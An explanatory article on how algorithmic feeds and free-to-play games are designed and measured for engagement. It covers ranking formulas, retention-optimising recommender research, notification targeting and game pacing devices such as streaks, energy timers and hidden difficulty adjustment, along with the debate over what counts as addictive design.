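# Engaging and addictive design in algorithmic feeds and games: where the line falls and who draws it

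## How feeds and games depend on attention, with four test cases

Addictive design refers to features of a digital product that critics say encourage compulsive or excessive use. Campaigners, courts and regulators all use the term now, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Most of the dispute concerns algorithmic feeds, such as those on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and free-to-play games. The companies behind both record in detail how people use their products, test changes on live users, and tend to keep the changes that increase use.

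An algorithmic feed is a stream of posts or videos that software, called a recommender system, picks and orders separately for each user. The system bases the order on predictions of how the user will respond to each available item (watch to the end, tap "like", scroll past). Early social networks had less to choose from. Meta (2025), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described a first era of social media in which everything in the feed came from friends, family and accounts that the user followed, and a second in which feeds also included posts from other accounts. The change matters for anyone trying to put the phone down, because a feed that includes strangers' posts doesn't run out in an evening the way a feed of friends' posts does.

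A free-to-play game costs nothing to install or start. Its maker sells items inside the game, such as character costumes, power-ups, and loot boxes, whose contents are random. Roblox, one of the largest businesses of this kind, is a platform where users build games for others to play. Players spend Robux, a virtual currency they buy with real money.

### How attention turns into money

Feeds depend on advertising revenue. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $59.4 billion came from advertising. About 3.6 billion people used at least one of the company's apps on an average day that June, which works out to roughly $16.50 in advertising revenue per daily user over the quarter, or eighteen cents a day. An extra ten minutes from one user is worth little, but a change to the feed that raised advertising revenue by one per cent would bring in nearly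 $600 million a quarter.

Advertising revenue is the number of ads users see multiplied by the average price of an ad. Over the year to that quarter, the number of ads rose 14% and the average price 12%, which together produced the 27% growth in advertising revenue that Meta reported. The number of daily users rose only 3%, so the average user saw about a tenth more ads than a year earlier. A company can increase ads per user by showing more ads per minute or by getting users to spend more time, and Meta's accounts do not separate the two. But Meta told investors in October 2025 that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, its text-based network, in a single quarter.

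Meta treats falling use as a threat to its income but sometimes accepts it anyway. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing to the US securities regulator, Meta says that some changes to ranking, made to improve the user experience, have reduced time spent. The company also promotes Reels, its short videos, though it expects them to earn less than its older formats for the foreseeable future. The statement about ranking comes from a list of risks, which lawyers write to cover everything that might go wrong, so it doesn't show how often Meta accepts a loss of time spent or how large the losses are.

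Free-to-play games collect their money from far fewer people. Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports an average of 151.5 million daily users but only 35.8 million monthly payers. Users spent 39.6 billion hours on the platform that quarter, or about two hours and fifty minutes a day for each daily user. Bookings, roughly the money that players spent in the quarter, were $1.92 billion, which is a little under five cents per hour of play, or about $18 a month from each payer.

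Companies also have reasons to want players who spend little or nothing. Covering Companies' *Roblox wants to grow up* (2025) describes Giselle, a young player who is on Roblox very often but gets Robux once a year. She has to wait for her birthday or make a slideshow to persuade her father. Roblox is betting that players like her will spend more as the hours and years add up. Players who never pay also give paying players someone to play with.

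The two business models overlap, since many games carry advertising too. Some offer "rewarded video", in which the player watches an ad in return for a benefit in the game. More than a fifth of the Roblox games that use it got over 10% of their in-game earnings from advertising, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). But an ad-funded feed earns from a user roughly in proportion to how long she stays, while a game can earn nothing from one player over months and take a month's wages from another in an evening.

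Investors watch usage as well as revenue. The highlights of the Roblox letter begin with daily users and hours, followed by revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Roblox's revenue rose 16% from a year earlier, but daily users fell 9% to 138 million and bookings fell 12%. After the report, the shares fell 19% in after-hours trading, even though the company had beaten its own forecasts. Mobilegamer.biz attributed the disappointment mainly to the end of 2025's explosive growth, and added that new safety and moderation tools had hurt engagement. A weak forecast for the next quarter probably also contributed, so the 19% fall can't be attributed to the safety tools alone. But executives considering a feature that would make people play less have figures like these in mind.

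### What the companies measure

An engagement metric is a logged measure of use. If someone opens a video app for five minutes at breakfast and forty minutes at night, the company logs two sessions, forty-five minutes of watch time and one active day. Roblox's *Discovery*, a guide for the platform's game developers, lists the metrics that help determine which games the home page recommends. They include the number of days a player returns, the time spent, the days played with friends and the Robux spent. They also include the share of new players who leave within one or three minutes, which counts against a game.

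A player can spend a lot of time in a game but rarely return to it. Roblox counts at most sixty minutes per player, per game, per day. Someone who spends five hours in a game every Saturday plays more than four times as many minutes a week as someone who spends ten minutes in it every day. But the Saturday player counts for sixty minutes and one day, while the daily player counts for seventy minutes and seven days. In *Boost Your Discovery with the Improved Recommended For You Algorithm*, a 2025 announcement with replies to creators, Roblox treated long, rare sessions and short, frequent ones as two patterns of play that it could now compare more easily. "Engagement" therefore covers several measurements, and a design that raises one may not raise another.

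Retention is the share of users who come back after a set interval. If 1,000 people install a game on a Monday, 400 of them open it on Tuesday and 150 on the following Monday, its one-day retention is 40% and its seven-day retention is 15%. Until June 2026, Roblox judged games by what players did in the first seven days. It then moved to twenty-eight days because it had found that giving too much weight to early activity favoured games with exciting thumbnails but little substance. These displaced games that players would have stayed with, which hurt long-term retention.

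Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery* (2026), which announced the change, argues that when players return to a game, bring friends and spend money, that is "strong evidence" that the game gives them something meaningful. That is surely often true, but people also return because they will lose something if they stay away, or because they have tried to stop and failed, and the retention figure is the same in each case. None of the metrics on Roblox's list comes from asking players whether they are glad they played. One user of nearly eighteen years, replying to Roblox's forum post about the same change, *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention*, complained that the home page kept offering him kinds of game he had never played and had repeatedly marked "Not Interested". One complaint proves little about the average user, but it illustrates that a person's stated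 wishes are a separate kind of evidence from their clicks.

To find out what a feature does, companies run A/B tests, randomised experiments that give two groups of users different versions of a product. Suppose a video app starts the next video automatically for a random half of its users and makes the other half tap for it. If the autoplay group watches thirty-four minutes a day and the tapping group thirty, and the groups are large, the company can attribute the difference to autoplay, since only chance decided who got which version. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than outside researchers can usually get. But it doesn't show whether people were pleased to have watched four more minutes, which the company would have to choose to investigate separately.

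A stopping cue is a natural break at which a user may decide to leave, such as the end of a chapter, the "next page" link under search results, or the screen that appears when a player finishes a level. A feed with infinite scroll has no such break, because it loads new items for as long as the user keeps scrolling. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the European Commission had objected to infinite scroll in preliminary findings against TikTok. TikTok rejects the findings.

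### Four users

People talking about feeds and games tend to conflate enjoyment, habit, compulsive use and addiction. Enjoyment depends on how the activity feels and whether the user is glad of it. A habit is behaviour that a cue triggers with little deliberation, such as reaching for the phone when the kettle goes on, and it may or may not be harmful. Compulsive use continues against the user's own intention or despite harm. Addiction, in the clinical sense, is a lasting loss of control over a behaviour together with significant impairment. Commercial advice easily mixes enjoyment with habit. Roblox's *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play* urges creators to make games that players enjoy enough to make them "part of their routine". Such a routine can be as harmless as a daily crossword, but it can also continue after the player has stopped enjoying the game.

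Four invented users make the differences easier to see.

The late-night watcher means to watch short videos for twenty minutes a night. She watches for two hours, and regrets it.

The forty-hour player spends the equivalent of a full working week in an online game every week. He has kept his job and his friends, is happy with how much he plays, and doesn't want to cut down.

The streak keeper uses an app for two minutes a day. She opens it only because it shows how many days in a row she has used it, and that number resets to zero if she misses a day.

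The loot-box buyer hardly plays at all, but he has spent his rent money on loot boxes.

A test based on time spent would raise the most concern about the forty-hour player, who is fine, and miss the loot-box buyer, who may lose his home. A test based on regret would identify the late-night watcher, but it is less reliable for the loot-box buyer, who may feel no regret until the rent is due, or may keep believing that the next box will make up for the others. A test based on pressure, meaning that the product penalizes people for staying away, would most clearly identify the streak keeper, who has the least to complain about because she spends only fourteen minutes a week. A test based on harm would identify the loot-box buyer but leave the watcher's case open, because her two hours might come out of her sleep or out of an evening when she had nothing else to do, and she would regret them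 either way.

The company's records do not distinguish these people any better. The watcher and the streak keeper both return every day, so both count equally as successes in the figures for daily return visits. If a new feature added an hour a week to both the watcher's use and the forty-hour player's, an A/B test would count the two increases as equal gains. The loot-box buyer logs little time and few sessions. He stands out only in the spending figures, where he looks like an excellent customer because the log records the purchase but not where the money came from.

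Small changes to the stories would also change the verdicts. If the forty-hour player lost his job over the game, it would have harmed him even if he hadn't played any more hours. If the streak keeper's app taught Spanish, and she had turned the counter on because she knows she gives up easily, she would have chosen the pressure, and a designer who removed it would not be helping her. Probably no single measurement could put the line in the right place for all four cases.

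People have begun to draw the line anyway. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for apps that it considered addictive and harmful to young people. Meta has since settled with a group of state attorneys general over youth safety, and *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the cost at $10 billion in one quarter's accounts. The public is divided. Among the readers who answered Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?*, one who signed as a physician asked whether her friend should now sue Coca-Cola over Diet Coke, while another described adults in his weekly support group who were struggling with social media. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers were now testing whether "addictive" is the right word.

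Two questions are mixed together here. The first is whether a design is addictive because of its effect on users (and if so, how many users and which ones), the way it produces that effect, or its makers' intent. The second is who has the standing to call it addictive. The late-night watcher knows what she intended, the company has the logs, a clinician can judge impairment, and a jury or a parliament can make its answer binding.

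## How a feed is ranked for engagement

When the late-night watcher opens her video app, software picks a handful of videos for her from an enormous stock before she notices any delay. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with more than 400 million daily users, the software must choose from about a billion videos in less than half a second, according to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Much of what follows about current practice comes from Kuaishou's engineers, because they publish unusually detailed accounts of their ranking, including live test results.

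### From a billion videos to six

Examining every video closely for every user would take too much computation for any company, so most rank in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a model that uses little computation to gather candidates and a more careful one that ranks them. The gathering stage can cut billions of items to thousands, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the image-sharing site Pinterest. Candidates typically include posts from accounts the user follows and items similar to ones she has watched. The second model never scores the videos left out at this stage, so she doesn't see them even if they would have ranked highly.

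Models then predict how the user would respond to each remaining candidate if shown it. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) lists eight such predictions at Kuaishou: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. When an accurate model predicts a 3% chance of a like, about three in every hundred such showings will lead to one.

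The system then combines the forecasts into one number per video:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability) + time weight × predicted watch time

Engineers can check the probabilities against what users later did. The weights reflect how much the company wants each action to happen, so engineers can't determine them from user data until someone has decided what the feed is for.

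Suppose an app gives 10 points for a like, 10 for a comment and 0.1 for each second watched. It has two videos to show a user, a bicycle repair tutorial and a clip of two neighbours arguing over a parking space.

| | Repair tutorial | Parking argument |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Predicted chance of a comment | 1% | 5% |
| Predicted watch time | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
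| Score with comment weight 10 | 1.0 + 0.1 + 4.0 = 5.1 | 0.4 + 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.9 |
| Score with comment weight 50 | 1.0 + 0.5 + 4.0 = 5.5 | 0.4 + 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.9 |

The order flips once the comment weight passes 40, even though the videos and the predictions about the user haven't changed. Weights can also be negative. Pinterest, for example, subtracts points for the predicted chance that a user will open an image and leave it within about a second.

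Scoring videos one at a time can fill the top of a list with nearly identical clips, so a re-ranking stage compares whole lists. On Kuaishou's main feed, one program builds about seventy lists from sixty candidate videos and another picks the best list. *SWIM* (2026) describes a week-long test on 5% of traffic in which a new program for picking the list raised time in the app by 0.351%. Kuaishou's users average more than two hours a day, so the increase is about twenty-five seconds a day each, or 2.8 million hours a day in total if all 400 million users got the change.

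The platform logs whatever the user does next, including scrolling straight past, as an example for training its models. Kuaishou's training system processes about 18 billion examples a day, and the company keeps training its newest model on live data after the initial training. During this later training, engineers remove the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time from part of the data. Long viewing therefore influences the model's recommendations more than short viewing does.

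### How the target moved

YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video to a user). A misleading title can get a click from someone who leaves five seconds later, and hardikp (2017) explains in *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* that ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish.

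*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (acolyer, 2016) outlines the method YouTube used, weighted logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks. In the weighted version, a clicked impression counts once for every second the user watched, and an unclicked one counts once. If 1,000 impressions produce 20 clicks and each clicker watches for 100 seconds, the weighted odds are 2,000 to 980, or about 2.04, while the true average watch time is 2 seconds per impression. The two figures stay close as long as clicks are rare, so a model built to predict clicks can predict watch time with little change.

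Facebook changed its ranking target after people began commenting, liking and resharing less in 2017. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes internal documents about the new target, "meaningful social interactions", which the company put together in a little over a month. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, an RSVP to an event 15, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A substantial comment from a stranger would then be worth 9 points.

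Facebook based these weights partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response.

Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, said Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent. Yet over 2018, ranking by the new measure of meaning also increased the time people spent looking at their feeds, along with daily users and revenue. In India it reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in eleven countries. Facebook was judging the measure by visits, and in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that it had stopped working as a way to increase them.

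The weights affected more than usage. A Facebook researcher found in November 2018 that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and warned that some publishers would take advantage of this. European political parties told the company that they had turned to more negative posts because positive ones no longer spread. Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in 2020, to zero. Staff had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", according to the document proposing zero.

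Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50 to 90 per cent, but this did not always offset a high score. An average post scored a few hundred points but some reached a billion, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of reporting by the Washington Post. After a 90 per cent cut, a billion-point post would still have a hundred million points, far more than an average post.

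TikTok's formula became public in 2021, when the New York Times obtained an internal document whose authenticity the company confirmed. *What makes TikTok tick* gives it as follows, with P and E presumably standing for predicted probability and expected value, and V for the value that TikTok puts on the action:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

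This equation has the same form as the score for the two videos above. The document calls it "highly simplified", as Gizmodo noted, and the values of V were not made public. The document gives the "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users, and Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is to keep you* reports that TikTok pursued this through retention and time spent. Engineers also knew that a user who saw only one type of video would get bored and leave, and Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* mentions two additions to the formula meant to prevent this.

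Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document, called the approach "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes him attributing TikTok's edge to huge amounts of data and to users who are happy to let an algorithm choose for them. If he is right, rules aimed at a special TikTok formula would not address what makes the feed effective.

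Twitter, since renamed X, published its ranking code in March 2023. Weights became public too, and helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* lists two of them: about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. At those values, a 1% chance that the user reports a post lowers its score by 3.69 points, which cancels nearly a 5% chance of such a reply. These weights favour conversation and heavily penalise posts that people are likely to report, but they don't penalise a post that people find hard to leave and don't report.

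### One model in place of many

X's 2023 code combined many services and used hundreds of hand-designed inputs. X's engineers published a replacement on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes it as a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, adapted from the Grok-1 model built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as quoted by LexisNexis. Another release followed on 15 May, and helloai found that it was essentially one transformer with a small amount of supporting code.

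A feature here is an input to the model, such as whether the user has replied to this author before. A model that learns its own features may predict replies better than one that relies on hand-made features, but better predictions don't determine how many points a reply should be worth.

Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the separate stages with a single model. Each video has a three-part code that runs from coarse to fine, so similar videos have similar codes. The model takes in a compressed version of the user's viewing history, which can include up to 100,000 videos, and generates the code of a video to show next, much as a language model generates the next word. When the 2025 report came out, OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two main apps. It had raised time spent by 0.54% on one and 1.24% on the other.

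A model that only imitates past recommendations can't do much better than the system that made them, so Kuaishou adds reinforcement learning, in which software tries out choices and learns to favor those that earn high rewards. This requires a reward, but according to the report, a good recommendation is hard to define. Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals, set on behalf of users, creators and the platform, and its engineers found weights tuned by hand inaccurate and impersonal. Instead, they trained a neural network to produce a single "preference score" for each user and video. But the formula used to train that network still contains a weight for each goal, which the engineers adjust. This moves the weights from the ranking formula into the training process, so someone who had only the code that serves the feed would probably not find them.

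The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the next version, in which Kuaishou based a reward directly on viewing. Raw watch time favours long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewing of videos of similar length. If a user watches 27 seconds of a 30-second clip, and that is longer than she watched 90% of comparable clips, the clip scores 0.9. Clips in roughly the top quarter of scores get a reward of +1, clips the user marks "dislike" get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

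Kuaishou tested this viewing reward against the learned preference score. On its main app, the preference score raised comments by 15.5% and time spent by 0.27%, both relative to the first OneRec. The viewing reward raised comments by only 0.9% but time spent by 0.30%. The engineers call time spent the most important metric and treat the others as reference values for the user's experience, so by their standard the viewing reward did slightly better.

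### Training for the return visit

A like arrives within seconds of the video that earned it. A return visit comes hours or days later, and may owe something to every video in the session, or to a rainy Sunday. Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimise for return visits anyway. Each time the user's app asks for videos, their system looks at her profile and recent behaviour and picks a fresh set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4, one for each of the eight forecasts. The ordinary formula then selects six videos. When the user leaves, a clock starts, and it stops when she next opens the app. The system learns to choose weights that minimise

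T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so each later gap counts for 5% less than the one before it.

Return times vary for reasons outside the app, so Kuaishou's engineers divided the actual gap between visits by a predicted one. Very active users come back quickly whatever they see, so the system learned one policy for them and another for everyone else. Because the system learns slowly from a signal that arrives only once per session, it was also rewarded immediately for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares. Kuaishou therefore optimised a mixture of return visits and engagement in the moment.

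The live test ran for more than a hundred days against a standard automated search for ranking weights. People in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often. Daily users rose 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. Cai and colleagues regard even a 0.01% gain in retention as statistically significant on a platform of that size. *ConAlign* (2026), which reports a 0.069% gain in Kuaishou's daily users from a different method, explains that most changes to a mature recommender either have no effect on long-term engagement or harm it.

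The definition of the gap can favour watching that cuts into sleep. Suppose the late-night watcher starts at 11 p.m., means to stop at 11.20, and opens the app again at 7 a.m. If she keeps to her plan, the gap is seven hours and forty minutes. If she stays until 1 a.m., it is six hours. Other things being equal, the objective scores the later night higher, because the gap is shorter and the formula has no term for what she was doing while she was away. Nothing suggests that Kuaishou's engineers intended this, and the correction for predicted return time may reduce the effect.

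Pinterest works on return visits without reinforcement learning, by looking for current behaviour that predicts whether users will come back. Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth predicted this change. Light browsing across many subjects predicted the opposite, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen. This counts in favour of the approach, because it gives a company that cares about return visits some reason to prefer absorbed use to idle scrolling.

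The Pinterest team also found that people came back sooner after sessions longer than twenty minutes than after shorter ones, with a median difference of about 2.7 hours. They acknowledge that this finding is observational. Someone planning a wedding will have long sessions and come back soon, but the length of the first session needn't have caused the early return.

Work on retention has since spread from feeds to search. *SaFRO* (2026) applies it to Kuaishou's search results and compares its method with Cai and colleagues'. For offline tests, the engineers built a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day.

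### Choosing the weights and the number of notifications

Companies choose weights by testing different sets on live users, because no theory establishes that a comment should be worth, say, 30 likes. Facebook ran three tests of its 2018 points at different strengths before the launch. Pinterest uses an automated search to propose weights, and its engineers pick ones that hold immediate engagement steady while improving retention. The people who choose the success metric for these tests therefore have more influence over the feed than those who propose particular weights.

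A test's result can depend on how long it runs. When Pinterest first penalised images that users quickly abandoned, its overall home-feed figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The engineers lowered the threshold for those users from one second to half a second and ran a second test for a month. Time spent rose 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer posts. To catch slow effects, companies also keep holdout groups, small random samples of users who go without a change for months after everyone else has it.

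Facebook ran a year-long test of this kind on notifications. In an *Analytics at Meta* post quoted by exde601e (2023), the company's analysts describe sending one group only the few notifications most relevant to them. Those users visited less at first, so a two-week test would have favored sending more notifications. Over the year, however, their use recovered and then overtook that of users who got the normal number, and their satisfaction rose too.

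Choosing whom to notify raises a further problem, because the people most likely to tap a notification are often those who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) dealt with this on Instagram by randomly dropping half of a certain type of notification, a daily digest of friends' stories, and comparing the users who got it with those who didn't. From the results it trained a model to estimate

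gain = P(active if sent) − P(active if not sent)

A heavy user might have a 95% chance of opening Instagram with the digest and 94% without it, while an occasional user might have a 40% chance with it and 30% without. Meta's model prioritises the occasional user because the digest raises that user's chance ten times as much, whereas a model that predicts taps would probably prioritise the heavy user. Using its own model, Meta sent far fewer digests and saw no fall in engagement.

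The rule spared heavy users some pointless notifications. But it gives priority to people who would otherwise have stayed away, including some who are doing so on purpose. If the late-night watcher has stayed off an app for three days to get her evenings back, this kind of model may rank her among the best people to notify.

Instagram has since added a penalty for repetitive notifications, which Meta worried would feel like spam and lead people to switch notifications off. According to Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025), Instagram multiplies each notification's relevance score by a factor between 0 and 1 for each way in which it resembles recent ones. A notification with a score of 0.8 might be multiplied by 0.5 for featuring the same friend as the last one and by 0.75 for being the same type, which leaves 0.3. Meta reports sending fewer notifications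 and getting a higher click rate.

Other companies watch for that too. *TIM* (2024) describes a system that sends notifications at the hours when a user tends to click. Its engineers require the share of people switching notifications off to stay neutral. In their test, daily users rose 0.1% compared with evenly spaced delivery. The share switching off rose 0.448%, which the engineers counted as neutral because a difference of that size could easily have been chance. That is reasonable, but a result this noisy doesn't rule out harm. In *Should I send this notification?* (2022), a system that accounted for long-term effects sent fewer notifications, got more of them opened and increased daily users. But in *HGenPush* (2026), Kuaishou's engineers still judge a new notification system by daily users, clicks and time in the app. The first version, which recommended videos, raised daily users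 by 0.126% and time in the app by 0.095%, and the complete system, which also recommends creators, brought further gains.

### What two hours of watching can mean

The average Kuaishou user watches short videos for two hours a day, as long as the late-night watcher does on a bad night. A retired man might watch fishing videos for the same two hours, enjoy them and go to bed when he planned to. If he and the watcher finish the same share of their videos, tap "like" equally often and come back at the same time the next day, their logs match. The formula then gives their videos the same scores, and retraining gives both of them more videos like the ones they watched. None of the forecasts in the formula distinguishes his satisfaction from her failure to stop.

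The companies argue that engagement is still the best available evidence of what people value, and this defence is stronger than critics tend to allow. People give up time to watch a video, whereas they give up nothing by making themselves sound more high-minded in a survey. Everyone who uses the app also leaves a record of what they watched, but few fill in questionnaires. Someone would also have to decide what should replace people's choices, and it isn't obvious why an engineer or an official should rank a documentary above the fishing videos. Cai and colleagues state flatly that retention "reflects user satisfaction", and Roblox makes much the same argument about its players.

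Users tend to leave when they dislike something, and a company that measures for long enough will notice. The companies' own experiments give this some support. Measuring watch time exposed misleading titles that ranking by clicks had rewarded. Facebook found in a year-long test that pestering people eventually drove them away, and Pinterest found that shallow browsing was linked to fewer return visits.

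However, this defence is much weaker for the late-night watcher, who doesn't leave. Facebook's result shows that satisfaction and use can rise together over a year, but also that they can diverge for months. The analysts knew about the divergence only because they had measured satisfaction separately. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modelled users whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences, and some companies now use survey answers in their rankings for much the same reason. The log is a good guide to what the forty-hour player wants, since he is happy with how much he plays.

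Retention figures may barely reflect a user's attempt to quit. Someone who installs an app on a Monday, deletes it in disgust on Wednesday, reinstalls it on Friday and is watching again the following Monday still counts towards its seven-day retention.

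## How games pace play and keep players returning

Game designers use the term "core loop" for the cycle of action, reward and upgrade that a player repeats from minute to minute. In a match-three puzzle, she lines up coloured pieces, clears the level and earns stars, and unlocks the next level. In a shooter, she plays a match, earns points and gets a better weapon for the next match. The reward can depend on chance, as it does with loot boxes. Levels and matches end, which gives the player a stopping cue that an endless feed lacks, but they usually end on a screen that shows her what she could do next.

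Designers usually explain why such a loop absorbs people with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of "flow", the deep absorption people can feel when a challenge matches their skill. Players get bored if a game is too easy and frustrated if it is too hard, so the game has to get harder as their skill grows. Flow can be one of the best things about a game, and the forty-hour player probably gets a lot of it. It also makes people lose track of time, which can be a problem late at night.

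Flow has a weaker record as a guide to design. In *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, Guo, Thawonmas and Ren reviewed attempts to match a game's difficulty to the player automatically and found mixed results and an "unhealthy reliance" on flow theory. Measurement is part of the problem. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) separates objective difficulty, the probability that a player fails a task, from subjective difficulty, which researchers can learn only by asking the player. Game logs capture objective difficulty, and very few studies have compared it with subjective difficulty.

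### Timers, streaks and seasons

Designers also use devices that act on the session as a whole: when it starts, when it ends and when the player comes back.

An energy timer limits how much someone can play before she has to wait. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) describes a puzzle game, similar to Candy Crush Saga, that starts players with five lives. A player loses a life when she fails a level, and the game restores one every thirty minutes. Players in the study won 39% of their rounds, and a round took about two minutes, so five lives would last roughly eight rounds, or a quarter of an hour. After that, the player can wait half an hour for one life, wait two and a half hours for all five, or pay. The game also has a "gate" at level 40 and every twenty levels after it, which blocks higher levels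 for five days unless she spends about a dollar. More players abandoned the game at gates than at ordinary levels, but spending also peaked there. Timers and gates give players a firmer cue to stop than anything in a video feed, but players can pay the company to keep going.

A daily login reward, such as a few coins for opening the game, encourages players to start a session but does little to prolong it, since they can collect the coins and leave. *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games, found that these rewards build a routine of daily visits, which exposes players to more offers. The study classes them among techniques that rely on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

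A streak, such as the streak keeper's run of days, puts more at stake than a login reward. A player who misses a login reward loses one day's coins, but if she misses a day of a 200-day streak, she loses the whole count. The penalty for staying away grows with every visit, even if the visits get no more enjoyable. *Playing to Pay* also describes games that use what players have already put in, such as time, items and achievements, to keep them from leaving. A streak can do this with only a number, even when sessions are as short as the streak keeper's two minutes.

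Limited-time events encourage players to play on the company's schedule. The PlayStation Blog's *Call of Duty* announcement for July 2026 lists limited-time modes, events, maps and weapons, all arriving with a new season of the shooter. A player who comes back in October may find the events over. Events also make a game's engagement data harder to interpret. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for studios, warns that players get excited about new content just because it is new, so early engagement can be "severely misleading" about long-term retention.

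A battle pass is a series of rewards that a player unlocks by playing during one season, often after paying for access. Suppose a pass has 100 steps, each step takes half an hour, and the season lasts sixty days. A player who wants every reward must average fifty minutes a day. Someone who already plays forty hours a week would finish in under two weeks, but someone with two free evenings a week would need to play for about three hours on each of them, which can turn the game into a chore. Studios also sell ways to skip steps. For example, a PlayStation Blog announcement describes a Call of Duty bundle that includes a battle pass and "Tier Skips".

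Obligations to a team can be stronger than any of these. If ten friends have arranged to fight a boss at eight on Tuesday and one of them is the only healer, she can't start late or leave halfway without spoiling everyone's evening. The pressure comes from people she likes, and she may value the appointment more than the game. Strangers can have a milder effect. Some shooters keep the same group, or lobby, together between matches, and others break it up. Infinity Ward, one of the Call of Duty studios, has claimed that half of players exit when lobbies disband, according to GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet*, though players call the figure misleading. If the figure is roughly right, breaking up the lobby works as a stopping cue. Yet many players ask for lasting lobbies because they like getting to know their opponents.

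### Choosing the board

In 2017, researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), a large American game publisher, described two systems that calculated how to pace play. Both systems are old now, but few companies have since explained their methods as fully.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, worked on a match-three puzzle with more than two hundred levels. They described a player's position by two numbers, her level *k* and which attempt *t* at that level she is on. After each round she moves to the first attempt at the next level, moves to another attempt at the same one, or quits. EA counted someone as having quit, or "churned", if she didn't play for seven days. From past players it estimated the share who quit after winning and after losing at each position. The number of rounds a player can expect to play from a given position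 onwards is then

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W) × R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L) × R(k, t+1)

where w is her chance of winning the round, c_W the chance that she quits after a win, and c_L the chance that she quits after a loss. The 1 counts the round she is about to play. EA could influence w, so it worked backwards from the end of the game to find the value of w at each position that would make the expected number of rounds largest.

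Suppose a player can expect 50 more rounds if she reaches the next level and 52 if she has to retry this one, and that 2% of players quit after a win. On a first attempt, perhaps only 2% quit after a loss as well. A win then yields an average of 0.98 × 50 = 49 future rounds and a loss 0.98 × 52 = 51, so the system should make the board hard. By the tenth attempt, perhaps 10% quit after a loss. If the other figures stay the same, a loss now yields 0.90 × 52 = 46.8 rounds, and the system should make the board easy. Because the formula is linear in w, the chance of winning, the best value is always the highest or lowest the game allows, unless a win and a loss yield the same number of rounds. A designer following flow theory would aim for the middle. EA's calculation instead makes each round as hard or as easy as possible, though a player who struggles several times and then breaks through may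 enjoy that pattern.

EA adjusted the difficulty by changing how the pieces were arranged at the start. The game had a hundred arrangements, and on one level players won 75% of the time with the easiest and 15% with the hardest. Xue and colleagues didn't want players to notice, because visible help would undermine their sense of accomplishment. A player who finally clears a level may therefore have been helped by an easier arrangement as well as by practice, and can't tell how much each contributed.

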